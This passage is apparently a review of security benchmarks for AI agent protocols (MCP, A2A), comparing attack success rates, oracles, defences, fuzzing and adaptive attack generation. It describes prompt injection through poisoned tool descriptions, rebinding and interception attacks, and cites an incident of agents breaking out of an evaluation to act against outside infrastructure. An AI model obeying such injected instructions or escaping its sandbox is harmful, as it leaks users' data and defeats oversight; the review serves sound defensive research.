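MCP has more attack benchmarks than A2A, and the benchmarks differ most in which system they test. *MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whole products. Its February 2026 version covers Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and the code editor Cursor 2.3.29 on its automatic model setting. The researchers ran 17 types of attack, 15 times each, and sorted them by whether they target the client, protocol, server or host.

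Attacks on the protocol succeeded every time on all three platforms. Server-side attacks succeeded in 75–78% of runs. Client-side attacks succeeded in 33.3% of runs on Claude Desktop, 66.7% on OpenAI's platform and 80% on Cursor. Host-side rates rose in the same order, from 58.3% to 81.7%. The platforms differed most on direct prompt injection, which never worked on Claude Desktop and always worked on Cursor.

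Yang and colleagues conclude from the 100% protocol figure that the MCP specification has a critical gap. That figure comes from only two attacks. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker intercepts messages and changes them in transit. In a rebinding attack, the attacker changes the address behind a domain name so that MCP traffic goes somewhere it shouldn't. The researchers gave the attacker the necessary position on the network in both cases, so the figure doesn't measure how hard it is to get that position, which depends a good deal on encryption and on how the operator has set up the server.

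This benchmark makes a distinction worth copying between attacks that the system refused and attacks that failed for unrelated technical reasons, such as a missing file. On OpenAI's platform, indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text is in material the agent reads, had an ASR of 0% and a refusal rate of 0%, because all 15 attempts failed for technical reasons. The ASR alone would have made this look like a perfect defence.

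Results for whole products are useful to their users, but they mix the model's behaviour with the effects of the product's instructions, filters and interface. In *When the Manual Lies* (May 2026), Liu, Tang and colleagues removed some of that variation by running eight models through the same client, the open-source coding agent Cline. Their attacker can only change a tool's description. The 32 test cases cover six kinds of harm, including leaked credentials, deleted files and unauthorised commands, and they ran each case five times per model.

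To determine whether an attack succeeded, scripts collect changed files and server logs from an isolated test machine, and a person confirms whether the forbidden action took place. The researchers also recorded whether the user's own request was completed, because an attack is harder to notice when everything else goes as expected.

The average attack success rate ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o, and all eight models completed more than 90% of the users' requests. Attacks that altered the description of a familiar tool succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 82.8% for attacks that introduced a new tool. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates don't indicate how often the attacks would succeed against the systems people use in late 2026.

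The exact figures also don't fit the stated design. With 32 cases and five runs, each model had 160 trials. A rate of 0.98 requires at least 40 trials in a harm category, because with fewer, a single failure would bring the rate below 0.975. Rates of 0.98 appear in five of the six categories, which would require at least 200 trials. The figures may reflect averaging that the paper doesn't describe. The general finding that these models usually obeyed poisoned descriptions would hold even with a fairly large error, but the ranking of models with similar scores might not.

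Liu and colleagues, like Acharya and Gupta, argue that models that are better at following instructions are easier to deceive, which Liu and colleagues call the "Paradox of Capability". Their evidence is thin because it depends on treating GPT-4o as the most capable of the eight models, although Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet are newer. Newer results also do not show the pattern.

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, October 2026) kept the agent loop, servers, tools and attacks the same and changed only the model that chooses the tools. Each model faced 375 trials, made up of 25 attack types with five variants each, repeated three times. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest average attack success rate, 44.3%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 45.1%. GPT-5.5 had 67.5%, Gemini 3.1 had 74.1% and Grok 4.3 had the highest, 81.6%. Two small open models with three billion parameters each, Qwen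 2.5 and Llama 3.2, fell between the Claude models and GPT-5.5 at 61.1% and 64.5%, so more capable models were not consistently safer or more vulnerable.

Even these averages partly reflect an attack that no model could have avoided. Rebinding redirects traffic without adding anything to the text the model reads, so it succeeded in every trial with every model and added four percentage points to each average. Birhan and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend reporting each attack individually, and separating attacks the model can see from those it cannot.

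### One name, several attacks

The table below compares the benchmarks. The entries for MCPTox, MSB and MCP-SafetyBench, all from 2025, are based on the comparison by Birhan and colleagues and the descriptions in *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), a review of MCP attacks and defences from the same research group.

| Benchmark | Attacks | What varies | What stays fixed | What decides success |
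|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, A2ASecBench | 6 types | Attack and domain; the model only for card spoofing | Official A2A sample application | Timeouts, canaries, choice of card |
| Yang and colleagues, MCPSecBench | 17 types | The whole product | Attacks and test servers | Breach of the researchers' own definition of a secure MCP |
| Liu and colleagues, When the Manual Lies | 32 cases of poisoned descriptions | The model: eight from 2024–2025 | Client and test machine | Scripts, then a person |
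| Birhan and colleagues, COPEX | 25 types | The model: nine, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Everything around the model | Trace checks for 10 types, a language model for 15 |
| MCPTox | 3 types | Poisoned tools on real MCP servers | Model not isolated | The tool calls made |
| MSB | 12 types | The stage of tool use under attack | Model not isolated | Results of execution |
| MCP-SafetyBench | 20 types | Attacks through server, host or user | Model not isolated | Results of execution |

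Several benchmarks use the same names for their attacks, but their ASRs are not always comparable because the definitions can differ. Tool poisoning succeeded in 100% of the runs by Yang and colleagues on all three products, but in only 26.7% of the later trials by Birhan and colleagues. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rate was 6.7%. In the later benchmark, "tool poisoning" means that a tool returns fabricated validation results to get past a security check. Most other researchers use the term for hostile instructions in a tool's description, so the lower rates don't necessarily show progress.

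Man-in-the-middle attacks show a similar gap, with a success rate of 100% in the earlier benchmark and 25.2% in the later one. In the later benchmark, the rate ranged from 6.7% to 40% depending on the model. Both teams intercepted traffic, but they must have counted different outcomes after the interception as success, because interception alone would not depend on which model runs the agent.

Birhan and colleagues scored six attacks in two ways to see how much the choice of oracle matters. One method used fixed checks on the recorded events, and the other used a language model that read the record and judged whether the attack had achieved its aim. The average ASR was 76.7% with the fixed checks and 83.3% with the judge. The difference for Grok 4.3 was 13.3 points.

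A judge is hard to avoid when success depends on meaning, such as whether an answer revealed something confidential, but it adds a second model whose errors affect the score. In the main experiment the judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two models with the lowest ASRs were also Claude models, so it was worth checking the verdicts with a model from another developer. GPT-5.5 scored the same trials again and agreed with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 84.2% of them, which means nearly one verdict in six depended on the choice of judge.

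Physical evidence avoids this problem but has its own limits. Liu and colleagues saw some DeepSeek and Claude models carry out a poisoned instruction, notice that the result did not fit the user's request, and undo the damage. An oracle that inspected only the machine's final state could count such a trial as a failed attack. If the agent had sent a password to an outside server, it could not have undone the leak.

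### Defences and the missing harmless tasks

Most of these studies also tested defences, with disappointing results. Yang and colleagues tried two defences on 11 of their attack types. On average, MCIP blocked 17.9% of attacks and Firewalled-Agentic-Networks blocked 28.9%. Liu and colleagues added filters based on LlamaGuard, a model that screens text for harmful content. The attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 84.4% for GPT-4o but rose from 98.0% to 99.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They attribute the rise to the filter interfering with Gemini's own cautious behaviour, but a change this small could easily be noise.

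A filter can only block attacks it can recognise. NeMo Guardrails did best against request forgery, probably because an internal network address is easy to spot. It did badly against half-open flooding, where each message may be an ordinary request with a detail missing, such as a hotel search without dates. A filter that blocked those messages would also block real customers. Li and colleagues recommend limiting how many unfinished tasks one client may have open. This would stop a flood without any need to judge whether a single request is hostile.

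NeMo Guardrails also had little effect on script injection. The researchers placed it between the user and the application, but in this attack the user's request is harmless. The hostile script comes from a remote agent on the other side, so the gateway has to catch it in the reply.

Birhan and colleagues achieved the largest improvement by using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a scanner, which they tested on eight of their attacks and four models. Scanning the user's request reduced the average attack success rate from 80.6% to 50.6%. Scanning tool descriptions and tool responses instead reduced it to 53.8%, and doing both reduced it to 41.2%. The success rate of the rebinding attack stayed at 100% in every configuration.

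One result makes these figures hard to interpret. In the attack called schema inconsistency, a tool's declared inputs do not match what the tool does. Without scanning, the attack succeeded in 80–100% of trials, depending on the model. Scanning only the user's request reduced this to 0% for all four models, even though that scan does not cover the tool. The scanner probably blocked the requests themselves, which ends the trial and counts as a failed attack. The requests may have looked suspicious, or the scanner may also block many ordinary requests, in which case few people would want to use it.

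None of the studies shows how often its defences would refuse an ordinary user's requests. Harmless tasks would measure this, but the benchmark has none. Li and colleagues wrote 300 harmless tasks but report scores on them only for capability cloaking, not for the system protected by NeMo Guardrails. Liu and colleagues recorded whether users' requests were completed under attack, but for their filter they report only the attack success rate.

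### Attacks and failures that nobody tests

Rostamzadeh and colleagues list 49 attacks on MCP systems, nearly twice as many as the largest of these benchmarks contains. MCPSecBench and COPEX both omit one of them, memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's long-term memory. This can affect decisions weeks later, so a benchmark that resets the system after every trial would never detect the effect. Neither MCP benchmark tests for server overload, although two of the six A2A attacks attempt something similar.

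The review also assesses which of 13 available defences could in principle handle each attack. Coverage is weakest at the network layer, which includes interception and rebinding. Ten of the defences cover no attacks there, and none of the 13 covers the poisoning of messages between agents.

The researchers based these coverage figures on their judgement of each product's design, without running the defences, and their tables sometimes disagree. ToolHive, for example, has 100% coverage of the registry layer in one table and covers none of that layer's attacks in another. The finding about the network layer is more believable because experiments support it. Scanning had no effect on rebinding in the trials by Birhan and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues could not apply either of their defences to the two protocol-side attacks.

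All 49 entries are attacks, as is nearly everything in the other benchmarks. The duplicate flight ticket and the misread hotel date from the Lisbon example would therefore not show up in any of these results.

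## How can new adversarial tests be generated automatically?

A fixed list of attacks becomes less useful as it ages. Developers fit their defences to it, so a better score may only mean that they have seen the test. The protocols change too. Since 2024, MCP's maintainers have added long-running tasks and elicitation, which lets a server request information from the user. In July 2026 they dropped the sessions that some older tests rely on.

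Even an up-to-date test suite can miss many unenforced rules. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran MCP's official conformance suite on the official Python and TypeScript SDKs, and both passed all 42 applicable checks. It then generated tests from the specification and found 32 cases in which an SDK failed to enforce a rule, or 25 if a gap in both SDKs counts once. The official suite had mostly sent valid messages, which can't show whether an SDK rejects invalid ones.

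Researchers generate new tests in four main ways:

| Method | Input | Procedure | Oracle | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template filling | A known attack and a description of an application | A language model writes versions of the attack for that application | The benchmark's existing checks, such as a canary | Attacks nobody has described yet |
| Fuzzing | Valid messages or a message schema | Software breaks the messages or their order | A crash, or acceptance of something the rules forbid | Harm done with valid messages |
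| Adaptive search | A target and a first attempt | A language model revises the attempt after each result | Monitoring inside the target | Harms the search does not aim for |
| Plug-in toolkit | Attack modules written by people | Software runs the modules against an agent | Whether the agent did what the module intended | Attacks without a module |

### Filling in templates

The A2A benchmark described earlier got its test cases from what Li and colleagues call a scenario adapter:

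```
Adapter: attacks × scenarios → test cases
```

The adapter is a prompt that gives a language model a description of the attack and the application, including the application's agents and a few example cases. The model returns a list of requests for a user to type to the host agent. To move an attack from travel to finance, the researchers only have to describe the finance application.

The published prompts suggest that the generated cases depend mainly on the examples. The prompts instruct the model to follow the examples strictly, and the sample attack description is labeled as background that plays no part in generating cases. For cycle overflow, all three examples are versions of the same request about flights and hotels. A hundred rewordings of that request will probably succeed or fail together, so they provide much less evidence than a hundred different attacks would. The adapter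 also produces only text for the host agent, so it can't generate a malformed A2A message or send two messages in the wrong order.

### Fuzzing a protocol

Fuzzing means sending a program large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs and watching for failures. Random messages work poorly against a protocol because most never get past the first step. A booking agent that requires a login, for example, will reject them at login, so the code that handles bookings will go untested.

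Stateful fuzzers follow the protocol for a while before they break it. The fuzzer in *EVSEFuzz* (2026), which tests electric-vehicle charging equipment, first sends valid login messages that it reads from a file. It then does something unexpected, such as sending a request when the other side is waiting for a response. AFLNet starts from recorded conversations and alters the client's requests. It uses the server's response codes and the parts of the server's code that run to decide what to try next. *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (2025) points out that recordings introduce a bias because they may omit features that real users rarely use.

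For MCP, Sun, Liu and colleagues use a method related to fuzzing but more targeted, in which each test breaks one rule. One field in MCP's message schema sets how much weight a client should give to cost when it chooses a model, and its value must be between 0 and 1. MCPGuard reads this rule from the schema, inspects the SDK and finds no check on the range. It then gives the SDK the value 1001. A rejection would show that the SDK does check the range, but the Python SDK accepted the value. Other tests leave out a required field or supply a malformed web address.

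Rules about behaviour are harder to test because they exist only as prose. For example, a server must not ask the user for information by a method the client has not declared support for. For each such rule, MCPGuard gives GPT-5.5 up to 4,000 characters of relevant SDK code and asks three times whether a check is missing. If at least two answers are yes, the rule becomes a candidate for closer review, which includes the surrounding code and, where possible, a test in a live session.

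That review confirmed 27 of 44 candidates from the schema (61%) but only 5 of 39 from the prose rules (13%). In one false alarm, the code excerpt contained no check that the session had started, but an outer layer of the SDK did check and rejected the request. Asking the model three times doesn't help with this kind of error, because it gets the same incomplete excerpt each time. Some of the 34 unconfirmed prose-rule candidates may still be real, since the review can end without a verdict.

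The SDKs' developers reproduced the confirmed findings, so the gaps are real, but it is less clear how much harm they could do. Of the 27 schema findings, 21 concern the format of a value, usually a web address. When Sun, Liu and colleagues sent 32 public servers malformed values in two descriptive fields at the start of a connection, all 32 accepted them. Those values do nothing until a program uses them. Servers were stricter when asked to read a resource with a malformed identifier. Of the 21 servers that offered this function, 15 rejected the identifier, five looked it up and found nothing, and one accepted it.

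Sending these messages required a client that did not use an MCP SDK, because an SDK's own checks can stop a malformed message before it leaves the client. The tester might then wrongly conclude that the server had rejected it.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a larger test of live systems, which covered 414 of 640 confirmed internet-facing MCP servers and led to 68 registered security advisories. An earlier scan by other researchers reached 7,973 servers but only checked how they handled authentication and never called a tool.

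Fuzzing also needs an oracle that detects the failure. A fuzzer that resends a purchase request could reproduce the duplicate flight ticket from the Lisbon example, but it would report nothing unless the oracle counted tickets, because the server neither crashes nor accepts an invalid message. Lotfi and colleagues argue that fuzzing A2A software can show that it departs from the specification, but can't reveal a gap in the specification that every compliant implementation shares. Every message in their attack on shared conversation contexts is valid.

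### Searching with feedback

In adaptive search, an attacker model uses the result of each attempt to write the next one. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to MCP servers that pass a tool's input to a dangerous operation, such as a system command, without checking it properly. The attacker can reach the server only by influencing the text that an agent reads.

1. A program analyses the server's source code for a path from a tool's input to a dangerous operation and identifies the tool.
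2. A language model writes four requests in different styles, each meant to make an agent call that tool.
3. An agent receives the requests and decides for itself which tools to call. Monitoring code inside the server records whether the attacker's input reached the dangerous operation.
4. A language model gives each attempt up to 10 points for reaching the right tool and up to 10 for how far the input got.
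5. If the agent chose the wrong tool, the next version changes the framing of the request. If it chose the right tool but the input got stuck, the next version changes only the input.

The last step keeps the two kinds of change apart because rewriting everything at once could spoil the part that already worked. The search also has to avoid spending all its time on one promising request, so it ranks requests by a reduced score:

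```
F = S_tool + S_input − P_request − P_path
```

Both penalties rise by 0.5 each time the search picks the request. A request with 10 points for the tool and 4 for the input starts at 14. After two selections its score falls to 12, so a fresh request with 13 points on another path ranks above it.

A scan of 39,884 public code repositories found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which have received numbers in the public CVE catalogue. The researchers counted a vulnerability only if the agent called the intended tool, the input reached the dangerous operation and they could observe an effect. This strict criterion is the main reason to trust the result, because reading the code alone can't show whether an agent would ever make the harmful call.

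Sun, Kang and colleagues tested VIPER-MCP on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 harmless ones. It raised no false alarms and missed ten of the vulnerable servers (7.7%). Two existing scanners raised false alarms on 24.6–43.1% of the harmless servers and missed 63.8–73.1% of the vulnerable ones. However, 67 of the vulnerable servers were in the set because VIPER-MCP had found them earlier. If it found all 67 again, the ten misses were all among the other 63, which would make its miss rate 16% on vulnerabilities that other people had found. That would still be a good result. The true false-alarm rate may also be above zero, because a tool with a rate of 2% could still raise no false alarms on 130 harmless servers.

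The method needs the server's source code and looks for three types of flaw. All three are bugs in particular servers, so the method can't show that MCP itself is unsafe.

Feedback also matters when testing defences. Li and colleagues tested the filter NeMo Guardrails, but the scenario adapter received no feedback from it, so blocked requests were not reworded and retried. The protection they measured is therefore a best case, since an attacker who could keep trying would probably get more requests through. A benchmark that allows retries has to report how many, because a success rate after 50 attempts is not comparable with one after a single attempt.

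### Toolkits with interchangeable attacks

*MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) organises 31 types of attack on MCP into a toolkit. Fifteen work through hostile tool descriptions and three through outside material such as web pages or a tool's output. The user is the attacker in another seven, and the last six exploit general weaknesses of language models. Each malicious tool is a plug-in, and the toolkit also supplies web pages, databases and code repositories in which to hide hostile text. Developers can add a module for a new attack without rebuilding the rest.

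The toolkit runs attacks automatically, but people still have to invent them and write the modules. The researchers did not implement some of the 31 attack types because doing so would have required them to publish a malicious server in a public marketplace or alter an installer. Guo and colleagues give results for 27 types, with ten trials each.

The efficacy score, between 1 and 10, combines an attack's success rate with its level of risk, the persistence of its damage and its difficulty. The weights come from the data, and factors that separate the attacks more sharply get more weight. This can produce odd results. Secretly reading a user's files and adding malicious content to them both succeeded in every trial and have the same risk level and difficulty, but reading scores 3.85 and adding scores 8.38 because only adding counts as lasting damage. Yet an attacker can steal a password by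 reading a file, without making any lasting change to the victim's machine. The weights also depend on which attacks are in the set, so adding a module can change the scores of all the others.

At least one published score doesn't fit the formula. File deletion and goal hijacking both score 8.08, with the same success rate, risk and persistence, although deletion has a worse difficulty rating. Judging by the other entries, that rating should lower deletion's score by about 1.6 points. The separate success rates are more useful than the combined score.

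### Can AI agents do the testing?

An AI agent could in principle do all of this work itself by probing a running system, forming a theory of what is wrong and writing an attack to prove it. *ProtoArena* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this with network protocols such as those for domain names, encryption and email. None of its 80 test environments involves MCP or A2A, but they are still relevant because each attack depends on how several components interact. In one family of attacks, for example, two web servers parse the same request as ending in different places.

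The agents have to submit a program that produces a specified effect in the running system, without ever seeing the target's source code. Miao and colleagues varied how much help the agents received. At the first level, the prompt explains the attack step by step. At the second, it describes the weakness and the layout of the system but gives no procedure. At the third, it gives only the points of access, the limits and the effect to achieve. The table shows how many of the 80 environments each model succeeded in.

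| Model | Step-by-step guidance | Weakness and layout only | Effect only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 28 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 30 | 20 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 19 | 9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 21 | 17 | 7 |

Even with step-by-step guidance, no model succeeded in as many as half of the environments. With the least guidance, the best and worst models differ by only three environments. Each model had one counted run per environment and level, so this difference is weak evidence of which model is better. The finding that successes fall as guidance is reduced is much more reliable, since it holds for all five models.

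Even the hardest level is easier than looking for an unknown flaw, because the agent knows what effect it has to produce and most of the attacks come from published work that the models may have seen in training. An agent testing whether a new version of A2A is safe would have neither advantage. Counterexample traces from a model checker could supply some of the missing guidance. Like the first level, a trace gives the steps that lead to harm, so the agent would only have to turn those steps into messages that a real server accepts.

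Agents used for testing can also cause damage. Miao and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and acted against outside infrastructure. The researchers ran their own agents in containers that could reach only the local target and the model providers' services, and gave the agents no access to the software that judged the results.

That software first checked measurements from the target system. Two language models then reviewed the apparent successes and could reject them, but they could not change a failure to a success. One of these judges, Qwen3.8-Max, was also one of the models being compared, though it hardly seems to have favoured itself. Both judges agreed with human experts on the cases the experts checked. Nobody reviewed the failures in the same way, so the process guards better against false successes than missed ones.

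### Checking the generated tests

A generated test can make its target look safer than it is if the attack fails only because the request is missing a field or names a tool that doesn't exist. MCPGuard reduces this risk by filling in all the required fields with valid values and then breaking one thing. A tester can also send the valid version of the message. If the server rejects both, the test doesn't show whether the server enforces the rule being tested.

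Duplicate test cases make a test set look larger than it is, and Li and colleagues describe no check for them. Their spoofing test calls for ten altered copies of each Agent Card, but the published prompts contain only nine instructions for altering a card, so either two copies share an instruction or there are only nine copies. Comparing the wording of test cases would catch exact repeats, but comparing the sequence of protocol steps each case triggers is more informative.

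Adversarial tests vary a good deal in realism. In one demonstration by Guo and colleagues, the description of a stock-price tool contains instructions, marked as important, to read and alter unrelated configuration files. Following them reveals a serious weakness, but an agent that refuses may still fall for a subtler attack. Li and colleagues' flooding requests, such as one for a cheap place to stay near Bangkok airport, are much closer to what a real customer might write.

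Coverage is the share of a protocol's states, transitions or rules that a test set exercises. Suppose a simplified booking task has four states and four allowed transitions between them. The test set contains an ordinary booking and a flooding attack that leaves the agent's question unanswered.

| Allowed transition | Ordinary booking | Unanswered question |
|---|---|---|
| submitted → working | yes | yes |
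| working → input-required | no | yes |
| input-required → working | no | no |
| working → completed | yes | no |

The two tests visit all four states, so state coverage is 100%. Transition coverage is 75%, because neither test includes an answer to the agent's question. In the Lisbon example, the user would approve the payment at this step, and an attacker might try to answer in the user's place.

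The tests also never try a forbidden transition. Four states form 12 ordered pairs, and eight of these are forbidden, including a return from completed to working that would reopen a finished booking. A fuzzer should attempt all eight and check that the server rejects them. Even full coverage of individual transitions would miss problems that require a longer sequence, such as a payment that goes through twice because the task passes through input-required twice. The much larger A2A state machine that Lotfi and colleagues extracted may also lack some transitions, so tests that cover all of it could still miss part of the protocol.

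Coverage of written rules is usually lower. MCPGuard extracted 485 behavioural rules from MCP's documents and found related code for 349 of them in the Python SDK and 339 in the TypeScript SDK. The remaining 28–30% went unaudited, and Sun, Liu and colleagues rightly don't count them as satisfied. They also warn that "covered" only means that the tool had some code to examine.

Human review catches errors that these measures can't. For ProtoArena, security experts wrote working attacks to confirm that the vulnerabilities could be reproduced, so an agent's failure is less likely to be due to an impossible task. For VIPER-MCP, two experts independently checked every server in the harmless set. Neither the templates nor the toolkit has a comparable check, so an attack that fails in those tests may have failed because the test was bad.

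## How can two protocols be compared fairly?

Most of the tests described so far ran under a single protocol. They can show that a system is unsafe, but not whether it would have been safer with different rules for its messages. To find that out, researchers have to run the same agents on the same tasks under two protocols and compare the outcomes. The difference is the protocol effect:

```
protocol effect = outcome(protocol P, model, tasks, attacks, hardware)
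                − outcome(protocol Q, model, tasks, attacks, hardware)
```

The outcome might be an attack success rate, a completion time or the share of requests that survive a crash. Everything in the brackets except the protocol has to stay the same.

A protocol can only be run through an SDK, though, with settings that somebody chose and an adapter that somebody wrote to connect it to the test. Suppose the Lisbon hotel's agent crashes just after it receives a booking request. One protocol's SDK might resend the request automatically, while another's returns an error. If the test harness resends every lost message itself, both protocols will look equally reliable, hiding the difference the experiment was meant to measure. If the harness leaves retries to the SDKs, the results will show that difference, but they will also include any differences in the quality of the SDKs.

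### One harness, four protocols

*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, compares A2A, ANP, Agora and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP). It leaves out MCP because MCP connects agents to tools.

The researchers wrote the agents, prompts and tools for each scenario once and reused them for every protocol. A thin adapter passed the messages to the protocol's own SDK and recorded times and sizes. Every agent ran on Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, an open model from 2025, on one server with the same software image and rate limits. The model's temperature was set to 0, which makes it choose the most likely next word every time, so the same input should produce the same output.

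It is unclear how Du and colleagues handled retries. In the main text, they say that the adapters preserve each protocol's own retries, reconnections and streaming. In the appendix, they say that they disabled retries and reconnections in the adapters and handled recovery in a common layer above them "to avoid bias". The two descriptions can't both be true of the same runs. If the appendix is right, the experiment has the flaw that they warn against in the main text.

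Three of the four scenarios measure performance. The fourth, on security, comes later in this section.

| Scenario | Task | Measure | A2A | ACP | ANP | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | A planner and a small team answer questions about documents | Average number of successes | 9.29 | 5.25 | 7.28 | 6.27 |
| Streaming Queue | A coordinator shares 1,000 questions among four workers | Completion time in minutes | 40.45 | 40.28 | 47.38 | 54.97 |
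| Fail-Storm Recovery | Eight agents in a ring search for answers while three of them crash every two minutes | Answer discovery retained after crashes | 98.85% | 92.41% | 86.96% | 81.29% |

The Streaming Queue result has the best statistical support. Agora took 36.5% longer than ACP, and the confidence intervals are narrow enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between ACP and A2A is too small to tell which is faster.

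The cause of the gap is less certain. Du and colleagues timed the encoding and decoding inside each adapter, which took 0.13 milliseconds per message for ACP and 4.00 milliseconds for Agora. The average request took 3.48 seconds longer under Agora than under ACP, so encoding and decoding explain almost none of the gap. They suspect that Agora is slower because it takes an extra step to select a procedure for each request, and ANP because it maintains encrypted sessions, but they timed neither process.

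Something besides the protocol may also have changed. The quickest reply took 0.24 seconds under ANP and 0.52 under Agora, compared with almost seven seconds under A2A and ACP. All four protocols carried the same questions to the same model on the same server, so it seems unlikely that the protocol alone made the model answer nearly thirty times faster under ANP. Some of the quick replies may have been errors.

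The researchers also repeated the scenario with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that the protocols ranked in the same order. But they report end-to-end latencies of 0.1 to 4.1 milliseconds, and no large language model answers that quickly. The figures closely match the adapter times, which exclude the model's work, so they aren't evidence that the main result holds for other models.

In the Fail-Storm scenario, the percentages in the table make the differences look larger than they are. Before the crashes, agents found answers to 14.7–14.9% of queries under every protocol. Afterwards the rate was 14.57% under A2A and 12.12% under Agora, a difference of about 2.5 percentage points, for which the paper gives no confidence intervals. The criterion for finding an answer was also lenient, because the prompt told agents to report success if a document shared any word with the question. Du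 and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the measure as a rough sign of whether messages still get through.

Recovery took between 8.00 and 8.05 seconds under all four protocols, which is what a shared recovery layer would produce. A prompt in the appendix has very different figures: 6.0 seconds for A2A, 10.0 for ANP, and the highest rate of answer discovery for ANP. If those figures come from an earlier version of the experiment, the ranking changed between versions.

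The GAIA scores are the hardest to explain. Du and colleagues attribute A2A's lead to its lightweight messages, but saving a few milliseconds should not change whether an answer is right. Lost messages or missed deadlines could, and an SDK might cause either one, rather than the protocol itself.

### Probing the connection

The security scenario, Safety Tech, has two AI doctors discuss ten medical cases with invented patient identities. A gateway registers the doctors and a coordinator puts them in touch. While they talk, the harness attacks the connection between them, inserting its probes through each protocol's own client software:

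| Probe | What the tester does | What a secure system does |
|---|---|---|
| TLS downgrade | Offers weak ciphers, obsolete versions of TLS or unencrypted HTTP | Refuses to connect |
| Bad certificate | Presents a certificate that is expired, self-signed, issued for another name or missing part of its chain | Refuses to connect |
| Replay | Resends old messages, and separately shifts the clock by between 30 seconds and 10 minutes | Rejects the stale messages |
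| Session hijack | Presents an expired session token or a false administrator token | Denies access |
| Sniffing | Plants canary strings and mock patient data in messages, then records the network traffic | Keeps the text unreadable |
| Metadata | Requests status pages such as /health and /metrics | Reveals nothing sensitive |

(A certificate is a file that proves a server is entitled to the name it uses.) None of these probes involves persuading a language model, so the model can be ruled out as the cause of most failures. Few of the attack benchmarks described earlier make this possible.

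Du and colleagues aimed to distinguish what a protocol's specification supports, what its recommended software stack provides, and what withstood the probes. For example, a specification might support encryption that the usual installation leaves off, and an installation with encryption on might still accept an expired certificate.

The published results have only one mark for each protocol and property:

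| Property | A2A | ACP | ANP | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS and transport security | no | no | yes | yes |
| Protection from session hijacking | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| End-to-end encryption | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Resistance to sniffing | no | no | yes | yes |
| Protection of metadata | yes | yes | yes | yes |

According to Du and colleagues, the marks show what each protocol supports under its "recommended or hardened" stack, and the probe results show robustness against this particular set of attacks. They name the share of blocked probes as a measure but don't publish it, so readers can't separate the three signals again.

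The row on end-to-end encryption, which means that only the sender and the final recipient can read a message, shows why this matters. All four protocols have a "yes", yet elsewhere the paper describes A2A and ACP as lacking it by default and says that Agora's security depends on how it is deployed. The "yes" most likely records the outcome of a leak test. The scoring rewarded systems for carrying the planted text without exposing it, which is a narrower achievement than end-to-end encryption. Agora fails this test in the copy of the results that the researchers supply to another part of their software.

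The row on transport security has a different problem. A2A and ACP are marked "no", but Du and colleagues say that both use TLS, so the mark apparently means that the tested installations accepted weak or misconfigured connections. Agora passed after the researchers configured it with strict TLS, thorough certificate checks and protected status pages, but they describe no such hardening for A2A or ACP. Strict certificate checking is a standard feature of web software and could be switched on for any of the four protocols, so this row may reflect differences in configuration more than differences between protocols. A fair test would use the same TLS settings for all four.

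ANP's results can more plausibly be credited to the protocol itself, because its design includes verifiable identities and encryption between agents. However, its adapter can skip identity verification during tests, and the paper does not specify whether that option was off in this scenario.

The quality of the oracles also varies. For replayed messages, the harness distinguishes a deliberate rejection from a timeout or server error. But for hijacked sessions, it counts a "404 not found" reply as a successful defence, although a server also sends that reply when the tester has the wrong address. Yang and colleagues took care to avoid this confusion between refusal and technical failure in their MCP benchmark.

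Du and colleagues compare protocols under controlled, shared conditions and say that their results are not a universal ranking. In the plain-language summary of *ProtocolBench* on the conference's website, they conclude that no single protocol is best for every situation. They also exclude adversarial workloads, so no agent is malicious and no message contains a prompt injection. ANP's five passes are therefore weak evidence of how it handles attacks such as Agent Card spoofing, which nearly always worked against it in the benchmark by Li and colleagues.

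### How much of the difference is the SDK?

A well-written SDK can make its protocol look better than a rival whose SDK is immature. Du and colleagues tested one SDK per protocol, and Agora's was only at version 0.2.0. They plan to compare several implementations of the same protocol and expect the protocols' ranking to stay the same, but they have no results yet.

The paper that introduces ProtocolRouter accidentally tests whether results change when the protocol stays the same. ProtocolRouter uses a language model to choose a protocol for each part of a system. When the parts use different protocols, bridges translate the messages, at the risk of losing some security guarantees. For the Fail-Storm scenario, the router chose A2A, which was also the best single protocol. Recovery time still fell from 8.00 to 6.55 seconds, and the paper presents this 18.1% improvement as a benefit of the router.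 But both runs used A2A, so the choice of protocol can't explain the improvement. Either the surrounding software changed or the measurement varies by that much from run to run. By comparison, switching between the four protocols had changed recovery time by less than 1%.

In the GAIA scenario, the router's most common plan used Agora for the early work and ACP for the final answer. Of the four protocols, these two had the fewest successes when used alone. Yet the router had the highest average score, 9.90, compared with 9.29 for A2A. This suggests that success did not depend mainly on the protocol.

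The researchers also tested the router's choices directly, on 180 modules for which experts had decided the right protocol. The router agreed with the experts on 71.2% of the modules when it had only descriptions of the protocols, and on 81.7% when it also had earlier performance results. This is evidence that a model can match stated requirements to stated features, but the test didn't check whether the features work.

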